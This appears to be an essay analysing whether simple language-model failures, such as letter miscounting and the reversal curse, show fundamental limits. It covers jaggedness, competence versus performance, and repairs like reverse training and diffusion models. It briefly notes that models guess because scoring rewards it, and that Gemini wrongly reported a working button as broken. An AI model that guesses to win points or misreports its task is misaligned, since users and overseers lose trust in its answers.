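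Reading bytes has other advantages, such as better handling of misspelled words, and experimental designs that merge the bytes into larger units inside the network avoid some of the extra computation. But no developer would switch to bytes just so that a model could count letters. That companies keep their tokenisers, despite years of jokes about models miscounting the letters in "strawberry", is therefore poor evidence of a fundamental limit.

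The trade-off is similar for images. One frame of high-definition video has more than two million pixels, and *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* points out that using a token for each would fill a model's entire context window, the amount of text and images it can take in at once. But the article also suggests that vision models may already have access to the pixel data and may be unable to use it because they are too small or inadequately trained. If so, the number of tokens needed for more detailed input doesn't explain the failures.

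The easy repairs also have a weakness that the table leaves out. The model must recognise when to use them, and Claude at first did not do so with Sotala's sliding puzzle. Training can improve this recognition too, but the improvement would have to carry over to unfamiliar problems.

### Whether the argument can be wrong

The claim that developers will fix a gap when they choose to is hard to refute, because its defenders can explain any gap that remains by saying that nobody cared enough to close it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a more definite version. He holds that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how easily people or programs can check the results, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. But a defender can still call any unsolved task unsolvable. Wei's main evidence is that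 AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. As he acknowledges, benchmarks rarely become popular unless they are easy to check, so this record is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

Some defenders have replied by naming a task and a date. Wei expects that within the next few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets his conditions. In a 2022 reply to Marcus on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave a 66% probability that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old on such questions. Beating a ten-year-old on a fixed set of questions would be a clear test, but "few or no embarrassing errors" is a much vaguer standard.

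Even people close to the work struggle to predict when a gap will close. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that he had expected models to be somewhat better at operating a computer by then. He called the shortfall "a sort of temporary lapse" and said it was well on track to be solved. In October 2025 Karpathy said that it would take about a decade to fix the deficits that kept AI agents from doing an employee's job. The following February he wrote that coding agents had basically started working only in December. His two statements are compatible, because coding is only part of what an employee does. But they make it hard to trust anyone's estimate of how long a particular gap will last, whether that estimate is short or long.

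A fairer test would establish what developers care about before anyone sees the results, and reasonable signs are their spending on training environments and the benchmarks they advertise. Suppose again that a failure has probability 0.9 if there is a fundamental limit. On a neglected task, the failure might have probability 0.8 without a limit, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 and seeing the failure raises a 50% estimate that the limit exists only to 53%. On a task that developers have worked on for years, the probability without a limit might be 0.3, so the ratio is 3 and the estimate rises to 75%. If the argument from priorities is right, the failures that deserve attention are the ones developers have tried hard to remove.

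### Gaps that developers wanted to close

Making things up is the most obvious of these failures. Language models have invented facts, quotations and court cases since the first chatbots based on them appeared, even though their makers have had strong commercial reasons to stop it. This counts against any simple claim that companies fix whatever matters to them.

Defenders can answer that training and testing encouraged models to guess when unsure, even though developers complained about this behaviour. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 10% sure of an answer should guess, because guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. If a wrong answer lost three points, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − 3(1 − p) points on average, so guessing would score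 better than "I don't know" only when p was above 75%.

This plausibly explains part of the problem, and it implies a fix that developers can test. It also weakens the original argument. If companies can reward the wrong thing for years on a problem this visible, then to close a gap they need the will, the money and a measure of success that captures what they want.

Karpathy gives a similar example from programming, the area where companies have invested most. He finds that models often write code that works but is bloated, repetitive and awkwardly organised. When he tried to get a model to keep simplifying microGPT, a very small program for training language models, the model couldn't. He suspects that training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one, and sees no fundamental obstacle: "The labs just haven't done it yet." He may be right, but companies that sell coding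 tools have good reason to want clean code, so the reward seems to be missing more because elegance is hard to measure than because the companies lack interest.

### Work that is hard to check

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Much important work has few of these properties. His example is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. He also notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

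People can make some work easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a mathematics problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests can save someone from tediously reading through a program. For work without an answer key, Karpathy suggests using a council of language models as judges, which he thinks could give reasonable results even for writing. He expects that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, and that some things will just be harder than others.

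Such judges can fail Wei's requirement that the check track real quality. A model trained on a judge's scores learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. If the judges miss the same implausible detail in a story as the writer, training on their scores cannot teach the writer to avoid it. Several judges help if they make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text are likely to share many. Judges could still bring steady improvement where good work is easier to recognise than to produce. They would be little use for the diet, because nobody knows the answer until the trial ends.

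### One repair at a time

Dwarkesh Patel objects that companies would not need to invest in a separate environment to teach models each piece of office software if the models were close to learning as people do. On Sotala's view, a repair should improve one skill without improving related ones. *LLM The Genius Paradox* provides some evidence for this, since models specialised in mathematics or programming still had trouble with simple counting. But the paper rejects the idea that an inherent deficiency causes the miscounting, because reasoning draws out abilities the models already have.

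A defender can reply that transfer matters less for software than for people. Every accountant has to learn Excel separately, but a company can pay once for an Excel training environment, and every copy of the model then has the skill. With enough money, developers could work through the valuable tasks one by one. Karpathy adds that businesses whose tasks AI companies have neglected can train models themselves, as long as they can check the results.

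This reply is strongest for tasks that many customers share, and weaker for the small decisions inside a job, which nobody lists in advance. When Karpathy had an agent build an app that sold credits, the agent matched payments to accounts by email address. A customer who paid with one address and logged in with another could lose the credits. The agent made this mistake in programming, the area where models are trained most heavily. A training environment for payment systems might prevent the next such error, but only after somebody had thought to include the case.

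Alexander himself warned against reading too much into a series of repairs. If ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, were improved so that it no longer greeted users again in the middle of a conversation, he argued, it would be slightly less stupid but still nothing like a human mind. Forecasters disagree about whether models are also improving on tasks that developers haven't targeted. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a debate in which Erdil sees no clear upward trend, or even a reliable benchmark, for general competence at acting in the world. He interprets failures on simple planning puzzles as signs of deep gaps. Barnett accepts that the failures are real but expects developers to overcome them sooner than Erdil does, largely by using more data and computing power in the later stages of training.

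## The case that each failure speaks only for its own cause

A model can fail a planning puzzle because it cannot plan, loses track of the pieces, misreads the question or stops writing too early. On the third view, a failure is good evidence about whichever part of the system went wrong, but not about the model's general ability. Karpathy's chess example suggests that the same is true of successes.

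This view goes against our habit of judging someone's wider abilities from their performance on one task, which works well for people. Someone who can do long division can almost certainly add. In experiments by Mercier (2026) and co-authors, participants accurately predicted another person's arithmetic performance from information about that person. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that the habit misleads us about machines, because a machine's success at one sophisticated task doesn't show that it can do the many other things a person who succeeded could probably do. Brooks is warning people who are too easily impressed by AI, but if machines' skills don't go together the way ours do, it is just as risky to infer a general weakness from one failure.

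### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity, from performance, what someone actually does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip, whereas someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

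Psychologists need the distinction to study infants, who can't explain what they know. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. But when researchers showed babies objects that rested on a surface and objects that floated without support, the babies stared longer at the floating ones. Firestone concludes that babies know about gravity and may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

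He wants researchers to take the same care with machines. Some image-recognition networks confidently give familiar names to meaningless patterns. One pattern, which looks to people like grey bars on a swirling background, gets the label "crossword puzzle". The network must pick a label from a fixed list and cannot answer "none of these", so this label alone doesn't show that it sees nothing the way people do. Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, asking them to choose between "crossword puzzle" and labels such as "bagel" or "starfish". People agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The result is modest, but it means the answer format explains at least part of the strange behaviour.

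Some machine failures still count as deep under this distinction. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone looked for a superficial explanation and found none. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. He accepts that this difference is deep, but only for networks of this design, which pass information in one direction from input to output.

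### Anthropocentric bias

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a model "knows" anything. In their view, researchers are careful about inferring competence from a model's successes but much less careful about inferring incompetence from its failures. They use "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something else in the test may have caused it.

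The main example concerns puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' scores fall, and took this as evidence that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the model to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If so, the lower scores reflect a weakness in counting and don't show that the models can't reason by analogy.

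People can step through the shuffled alphabet, even though they have to count too. Millière and Rathkopf grant this but suggest that the task is easier for people because they can look back at the printed letters. An experimenter could find out whether counting is the model's problem by numbering the letters for it. If its scores still stayed low, Lewis and Mitchell would have a much better case.

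Sometimes the comparison between people and models is unfair. Lakretz and colleagues reported that people beat language models at matching a verb to a distant subject in heavily nested sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

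The argument that simple failures reveal a fundamental limit assumes that a system that had learned the general rule would not fail. People who think each failure is evidence only of its own cause challenge this assumption with a study by Nanda and colleagues of small transformers trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. A network could already contain a general method for these sums while memorised answers still interfered with its results on new ones. A later stage of training removed the memorised answers and the errors.

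People can also apply too strict a standard to machines. Millière and Rathkopf object to dismissing a model's method merely because it differs from the human one. A model that has learned a general way to add can add, even if its method is unfamiliar. Looking up memorised sums doesn't count as adding, because it gives no answer for a new sum. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner describes a related bias he calls anthropofabulation, which is scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. An example would be faulting a model for failing to solve an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi when many people can't either.

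Defenders of AI could use the distinction to excuse any failure. A claim that a model is competent "under ideal conditions" means little unless someone specifies the conditions and tests the model under them. Millière and Rathkopf accept that successes and failures are both "defeasible evidence", meaning that later findings can overturn what either seems to show. Competence also does little for a customer who gets a wrong answer. It matters more for predicting later models, because developers may be able to remove whatever interfered with it.

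### Jaggedness

The idea of jaggedness comes from an experiment on office work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On a task that seemed about as difficult but was outside the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it.

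GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are little evidence about current ones. The more lasting lesson is that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. This weakens any argument that a skill is basic because people find it easy, and that a model without it must therefore lack everything built on it.

In December 2025, Karpathy used the term in *2025 LLM Year in Review* to describe how models' abilities "spike" around the checkable tasks they train on.

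Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, point out that jaggedness is a comparison with people. People are uneven too, and a model looks jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure this. For each task i they take the model's score xᵢ and the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of human scores:

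zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Capping zᵢ at, for example, 3 in either direction keeps one extreme result from dominating. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped values across tasks. A model with the same zᵢ on every task has an index of 0, whether it is above or below people.

| Model | Competition mathematics (z) | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (z) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
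| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model was better at both tasks, and it was less jagged because it improved more at its weaker one. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. Two tasks are too few to show a trend, and ARC is a well-known benchmark that developers have good reason to work on.

### How one gap can hold up a whole job

A failure can matter a great deal in practice and still reveal little about a system's intelligence. Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, gives an example in *The Shape of AI*, on his blog One Useful Thing. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The system did in two days what would normally take one person about twelve years, and it was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email study authors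 to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, yet they meant that a person still had to be involved. Both gaps came from limits on what the system could access and had little to do with its intelligence.

A single weak step can make a whole job fail most of the time. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any of them fails. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 20% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 18% of the time. Raising the weak step to 99% would bring the total to about 90%, but someone who saw only the 18% figure might conclude that the system was far from ready.

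Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. His example is slide presentations. Models could already summarise a book well, but they had to build each slide by writing code, and the results were dull. Once Google's image generator could draw readable text, its NotebookLM product could produce each slide as a picture. Mollick expects more sudden jumps like this, but he also thinks each one leaves new gaps for people to fill.

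In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives reasons to expect gaps in AI's abilities to persist. Some work is hard to check, some is physical, and some has to withstand people who are trying to trick the system. In other cases, the information needed is hard to put into a prompt. One of her colleagues manages grants through several awkward university websites, with partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to ask when something doesn't work. This doesn't require exceptional intellect, but a model without that knowledge would struggle. Toner stresses that gaps could last even if AI eventually surpasses people at most things and causes great disruption before then.

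### A classification of failures

A common scheme makes it easier to sort failures by cause. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the research and classifies each failure by its type and by the kind of reasoning involved. That reasoning can be informal, such as everyday and social judgement, formal, such as logic and mathematics, or embodied, which concerns the physical world.

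| Type | What it means | Example | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Comes from the model's design or training and affects many tasks | Reversal curse, miscounting | Different training data or a different design |
| Application-specific | Affects a particular field | Misjudging what another person believes | Methods made for that field |
| Robustness | Answers change when an irrelevant detail changes | Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question | More varied training examples |

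Calling a failure "fundamental" here is a weaker claim than calling it a "fundamental limit". Song and colleagues classify the reversal curse as fundamental, but they also describe repairs that change only the training data. They are more pessimistic about counting, and recommend changing the design of the models to address it. The types also overlap. For instance, Song and colleagues classify human-like biases as fundamental but say that these show up as robustness problems. Researchers therefore still need to find a failure's cause after placing it in the table.

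Their survey mainly covers the model, but a product can also fail outside the model. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) separates errors inside the model from problems with the prompt and faults in the surrounding software. The voice-mode error about "seventeen" involved both the model and the software around it.

### Four questions to ask about a failure

Showing what causes a failure takes more than a plausible explanation. The best evidence is that changing the supposed cause changes the error, and Millière and Rathkopf add that researchers can look inside the model for the mechanism. Song and colleagues list several failures whose causes remain unclear, including trouble combining facts that the model can handle separately, so it is too early to dismiss these failures as narrow.

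If a failure disappears when the model has the relevant information in context, more time to reason, or a tool, the system has the ability, and the remaining problem is getting the model to use it unprompted, as with Claude and the sliding puzzle. The kind of help that works also indicates the cause, since a fact in the prompt makes up for poor recall and code makes up for inexact calculation. Failures that persist despite all this help, as on about half of Fable 5's picture questions, are better evidence of a missing ability.

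Firestone describes image networks that called a picture of a cat with elephant skin an elephant because they relied on texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer revealed the object, and the networks began to classify images like the cat by shape. The training had changed how they classified images rather than only teaching them the answers to particular pictures.

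When a repair doesn't transfer, the likely explanation depends on how similar the tasks are. If a model learns to count letters in "strawberry" but not in "cranberry", it has probably learned an answer instead of a method, as the first view predicts. If it learns to count letters in any word but gets no better at planning, the two failures probably have separate causes, as the third view predicts.

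How much a failure matters depends partly on whether important work requires the missing skill. Toner describes an experiment in which AI models sold merchandise online. Gemini reported that the store's publish button didn't respond, but the button worked and Gemini was failing to click it properly. Clicking a button requires no deep understanding, but a system that can't do it reliably can't do most office work. A model could miscount letters for years without much harm, though, if nobody used it for work that depended on spelling.

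### Whether narrow causes add up to a general one

Critics can object that after enough narrow explanations, it is sensible to conclude that something general is wrong. Song and colleagues provide some support for this. They find fundamental failures in all three kinds of reasoning, and to explain them they repeatedly cite next-token training, the way attention spreads across a complicated task, and learning from text without acting in the world. Morris and colleagues similarly call jaggedness a structural property of current designs and of the way developers scale them up.

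If the failures share a cause, they should tend to occur together, and removing that cause should fix several at once. Something like this has already happened. Mollick told Sana Labs that reasoning models turned out to be really good at tasks AI had been bad at, and that this suddenly changed the shape of the frontier. So some of the earlier failures probably shared a cause, which was that models had too little room to work in steps. Training removed much of that cause, and the improved systems were still language models, so a shared cause need not be a fundamental limit.

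The objection is harder to answer if the causes are separate. Suppose a job draws on 100 small skills, and for each one the model has an independent 1% chance of an unnoticed gap. The chance that it has no gaps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Such a model would be generally unreliable without having any general defect. Unlike a fundamental limit, though, this problem shrinks as developers find and repair gaps. Halving the chance of a gap to 0.5% per skill would raise the chance of having none to about 61%.

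It would help to know whether new causes of failure are running out. Under a statistical rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, the probability that the next failure has a new cause is about the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the number of failures recorded. If a company logged 200 failures and 30 causes appeared only once, the probability would be about 15%. The rule requires a representative sample of failures from ordinary use. The lists that critics publish aren't representative, because critics favour striking examples and leave out repeats.

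## Why the reversal curse happens and what its repairs achieve

The reversal curse is easier to study than most brittle failures, whose proposed causes are guesses that fit the errors. Researchers can invent the facts, choose the order in which to present them to a model, and prove what training does to a simple network.

In a famous example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often her name came first in GPT-4's training text. The main experiment in the 2023 paper that named the curse therefore used fictional people.

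### The experiments of 2023

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to make up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They then trained GPT-3 further on short sentences about these people. The name always came first for 30 of the facts, and the description always came first for another 30. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings in the same order, because earlier work had found that paraphrases help models generalise from a statement. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

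| Order in training | Correct when the question has the same order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These results are for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. The 50% is low partly because the scoring required an exact match, which is harder to produce for a description than for a name.

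A model can answer wrongly and still have partial knowledge, so the researchers also checked the probabilities it assigned to names. If it had formed even a weak link from the description to the name, the correct name should have been somewhat more probable than a random name from the same training data. They found no detectable difference in any of 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3, the largest of which had 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. In one run with the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random name.

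The researchers tried different training settings, a model from the Llama family and a dataset of 40,000 documents instead of 3,600, but none of these removed the failure. In another experiment, they trained some models on sentences of the form "Answer this question with this answer" and others on the same instruction in the opposite order, "Answer with this answer when you see this question". When asked the questions, Llama models of three sizes got more than 80% right after the first kind of training and less than 7% after the second.

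The failure disappeared when the prompt contained the fact and three worked examples. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, then reversed at least 96% of the facts, and the larger ones reversed all of them. The model with 175 billion parameters could not make the same inference from its weights.

For real people, the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they asked for the child in each pair, it succeeded 33% of the time. Comparing these two figures, as people usually do, understates the gap, because the second question covered only pairs that GPT-4 had supplied itself, so its success in the first direction was 100% on those pairs. The 33% is also a lenient measure, since it counts a question as answered if at least one of ten attempts was right. GPT-4's privacy training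 may have made it less likely to name relatives, but Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### How training leaves the reverse direction empty

Next-token training on "A is B" teaches a model to produce B after reading A, but the model learns to produce A after B only if some training text has that order.

The simplest model that shows the effect is a table of association scores. Each row is a token the model has just read, and each column is a token that might come next. If S(x, y) is the score for y after x, the probability of y is

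P(y | x) = exp S(x, y) / Σ exp S(x, z)

where the sum runs over every token z. When y follows x in the training text, S(x, y) rises by η(1 − P(y | x)) and the score of every other token z in the same row falls by η·P(z | x), where η is the step size. No other row changes.

Suppose there are only four tokens, all scores start at zero, and η is 1. The model trains once on "Daphne film" and once on "Uriah song".

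| Token just read | Daphne | Uriah | film | song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Uriah | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| song | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training has raised the probability of "film" after "Daphne" from 25% to about 48%, and more training would bring it close to 100%. The probability of "Daphne" after "film" is still 25%, which is chance, and more training won't change it. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) prove this for a model of this kind in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, as a simpler counterpart to a 2024 proof by Zhu and colleagues. This matches the result for GPT-3, which gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

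A real network has no such table. It computes its scores from shared parameters, so raising one score could also raise others, including the reverse score. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a one-layer transformer whose scores come from the product of two sets of weights, training on forward facts alone leaves the correct reverse answer with exactly the same score as every other candidate name. The theorem assumes that the attention is fixed and that a relation such as "wife" is represented as the exact opposite of "husband". It doesn't cover full-sized models, but its prediction agrees with the experiments on them.

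Berglund and colleagues sketch how the same thing could happen in a large network. Training on "Daphne is the director" may change the network's representation of Daphne to include the film. It may not change the representation of the film to include Daphne, even though that would also make sense. Each update only reduces the error on the current prediction, which went from Daphne to the film.

Other evidence points to word order. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples in the reverse order. Even for translation into Mandarin, training texts that put the Mandarin before the English had little influence. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested whether models fail because they don't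 learn that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of". In its controlled data, models did learn this, and training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal.

Most users never notice the curse because common facts appear online in both orders. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that most facts are not common, and a fact that appears only once appears in only one order. Even well-known song lyrics usually appear in one order, because people almost always quote them forwards. In March 2024, GPT-4 could give the line of the American national anthem that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", but it gave the wrong line when asked what comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", although both questions concern the same pair of lines.

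### Newer models

Jeon and colleagues repeated the strict test, with training in one direction only, on newer models than GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first Llama models, which are long out of date. Qwen-3.5 4B, a small reasoning model, learned 99% to 100% of a set of parent–child facts in the direction it was trained on, but answered only 1% to 3% correctly in the other direction. The researchers conclude that reasoning models don't automatically avoid the curse. However, they limited every answer to 32 tokens, which left the model almost no room to reason.

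The theory predicts roughly this result for any model that learns by next-token training, however capable it is otherwise. The failure is therefore almost no evidence either way on most questions about a new model's general ability.

The newest broad test of leading models instead measures how well they recall real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the missing name and asked for the name. To test recall, they left out the passage and asked two direct questions and two reverse ones, meaning questions whose answer comes first in the Wikipedia text. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it got all four questions right more than half the time.

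The 13 models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The leading models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33% of them. They did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall without it, and it helped most with obscure facts and reverse questions. So the curse still affected strong models trained on most of the internet, though much less than it affected GPT-3 in the laboratory.

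The reverse deficit vanished when the questions were multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it. They are right in one sense, but the result doesn't show that the model has a link from B to A. In their example, Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can start from Oasis and check whether the Boardwalk fits, which uses only the forward link. In the score table, the model can pick out Daphne using her row even if the "film" row is all zeros.

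The same trick might explain why reasoning helps. A model that can write before answering can propose some bands from Manchester and recall where each one first played. This would work when the question narrows down the candidates, but not when it gives a description that could fit anyone.

### Reversed text and its side effects

The most direct repair is to train on text in both directions. Golovneva and colleagues added a reversed copy of the training text to the original. Reversing the order of all the words turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so they also tried two versions that keep some words in their original order. One reverses the sentence but leaves names intact. The other cuts the text into random pieces of up to 25 tokens and reverses the order of the pieces.

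They tested this on invented celebrities with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. When training put the name first, using random pieces raised reverse accuracy from 0% to 99%. When training put the description first, it raised reverse accuracy from 4% to 70%. Keeping names intact gave 90% in the first case but only 6% in the second, where the answer was a long description that the method had broken into single words.

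The gains were much smaller for real facts. The team trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in both directions and compared it with one trained on two trillion tokens forwards, so both used the same amount of computation. Given a parent's name and ten attempts, the ordinary model named the celebrity child 3.9% of the time and the best reverse-trained one 10.4%. Both models were small and recalled little about celebrities in either direction. On standard tests, the version with random pieces averaged 48.8%, compared with 49.4% for the ordinary model, so replacing half the training text with reversed text did little harm.

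A test with made-up biographies shows how narrow the improvement can be. After reverse training with names kept intact, a model gave a person's full name from six biographical details 99% of the time. When asked for the last name alone, it was right 0.3% of the time, because it had to write the first name before it could retrieve the last. When the question gave only the birth date, accuracy on the full name stayed at zero. The name comes after all the other details in the reversed biography, so the model had learned to produce it from all of them together.

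### Filling in gaps

Another repair changes what the model has to predict. In masked training, the software hides part of a sentence and the model fills the gap using the words on both sides. If "Daphne" is hidden in "Daphne directed the film", the model has to predict the name from "directed the film". In the score table, this raises the entry in the "film" row that ordinary training leaves at zero.

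Diffusion language models take this approach furthest. They train on text with randomly hidden tokens and generate text by filling in a completely hidden sequence over several rounds. Jeon and colleagues trained two diffusion models and three next-token models on facts stated in one direction, then tested them on the reverse. T-REx is a collection of facts, each made up of an entity, a relation and a description.

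| Model | Kind | Trained parent to child | Trained child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | diffusion | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | diffusion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | next-token | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | next-token | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | next-token | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The parents and children are real people, so the models may have already been trained on some of the facts. But the same applies to the next-token models, which still did badly.

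Jeon and colleagues argue that gap-filling alone doesn't explain the improvement. The model practises on "___ directed the film", where the gap comes before the film, but the reverse question puts the gap after it. Learning the first could easily leave the second unchanged. In their one-layer model, the support that the token B gives to the answer A is

α × Y(A, B)

where Y(A, B) is the stored association, which is the same wherever B stands, and α is the attention the gap pays to B, which depends on their positions. Training in one order raises Y. The reverse question benefits if α is still large enough once the positions have changed.

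They tested this on sequences of ten tokens by changing only how the network represents position. Reverse accuracy was 11.5% with a scheme that mixes position into the stored association. It was 43.1% with RoPE, the scheme most current models use, which lets position affect only the attention, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adds a distance term to the attention score. All three versions answered at least 98% of the forward questions correctly. This is good evidence for their explanation, since the data and network size stayed the same and reverse accuracy changed as the theory predicted.

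### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues supplemented the training facts with sentences that contain no information, without changing the training objective or the order of the facts. Alongside "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", the model was trained on "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". No training sentence required the model to produce Alice's name from Bob's. Yet a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 100 random couples correctly answered nearly half of the questions about who each man's wife was, compared with none when it was trained on the forward facts alone.

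An empty sentence can help because of a general tendency of this kind of training. Many different score tables fit the same training data, and in Ma and colleagues' simplified network training settles on the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours simple patterns. For a table with two rows, (a, b) and (c, d), the nuclear norm is

√(a² + b² + c² + d² + 2|ad − bc|)

In a table for one couple, Alice has the first row and Bob the second. The training data fix the entry from Alice to Bob at 1, and the reverse entry is x. If that is the only fact given and the two identity entries are 0, the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0, so the simplest table leaves out the reverse fact. If the extra sentences also fix the entries from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob at 1, the norm becomes √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|). This is about 2.24 at x = 0 but falls to its minimum of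 2 at x = 1, so the simplest table now includes the reverse fact.

The result is elegant, but the repair is fragile. When the extra sentence was the plainer "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse anything. Accuracy also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on one training setting, weight decay. It was close to 100% for single-token names but fell to 10% for three-token names. Early in training, the model also learned a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

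Still, Ma and colleagues' experiment counts against calling the reversal curse a fundamental limit. They removed much of the failure in an ordinary transformer, using next-token training and no reversed facts. Golovneva and colleagues had already removed nearly all of it by training on reversed text.

### Whether a repaired model has learned to reverse

Once people learn that "A is the mother of B" means "B is the child of A", they can reverse any new fact of that form. A repair that gave a model this ability would be far more useful than one that added the reverse of each fact separately.

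Ordinary training does not teach a model to reverse facts, even when the data include many examples of reversal. In one test, Golovneva and colleagues included both directions for half of their made-up pairs. A model could have inferred the rule from these and applied it to the other half, but with standard training it got none of those right. They therefore think greater size alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Berglund and colleagues add that a good learner would pick up the pattern without special data, because when "A is B" appears in human writing, "B is A" is more likely to appear elsewhere.

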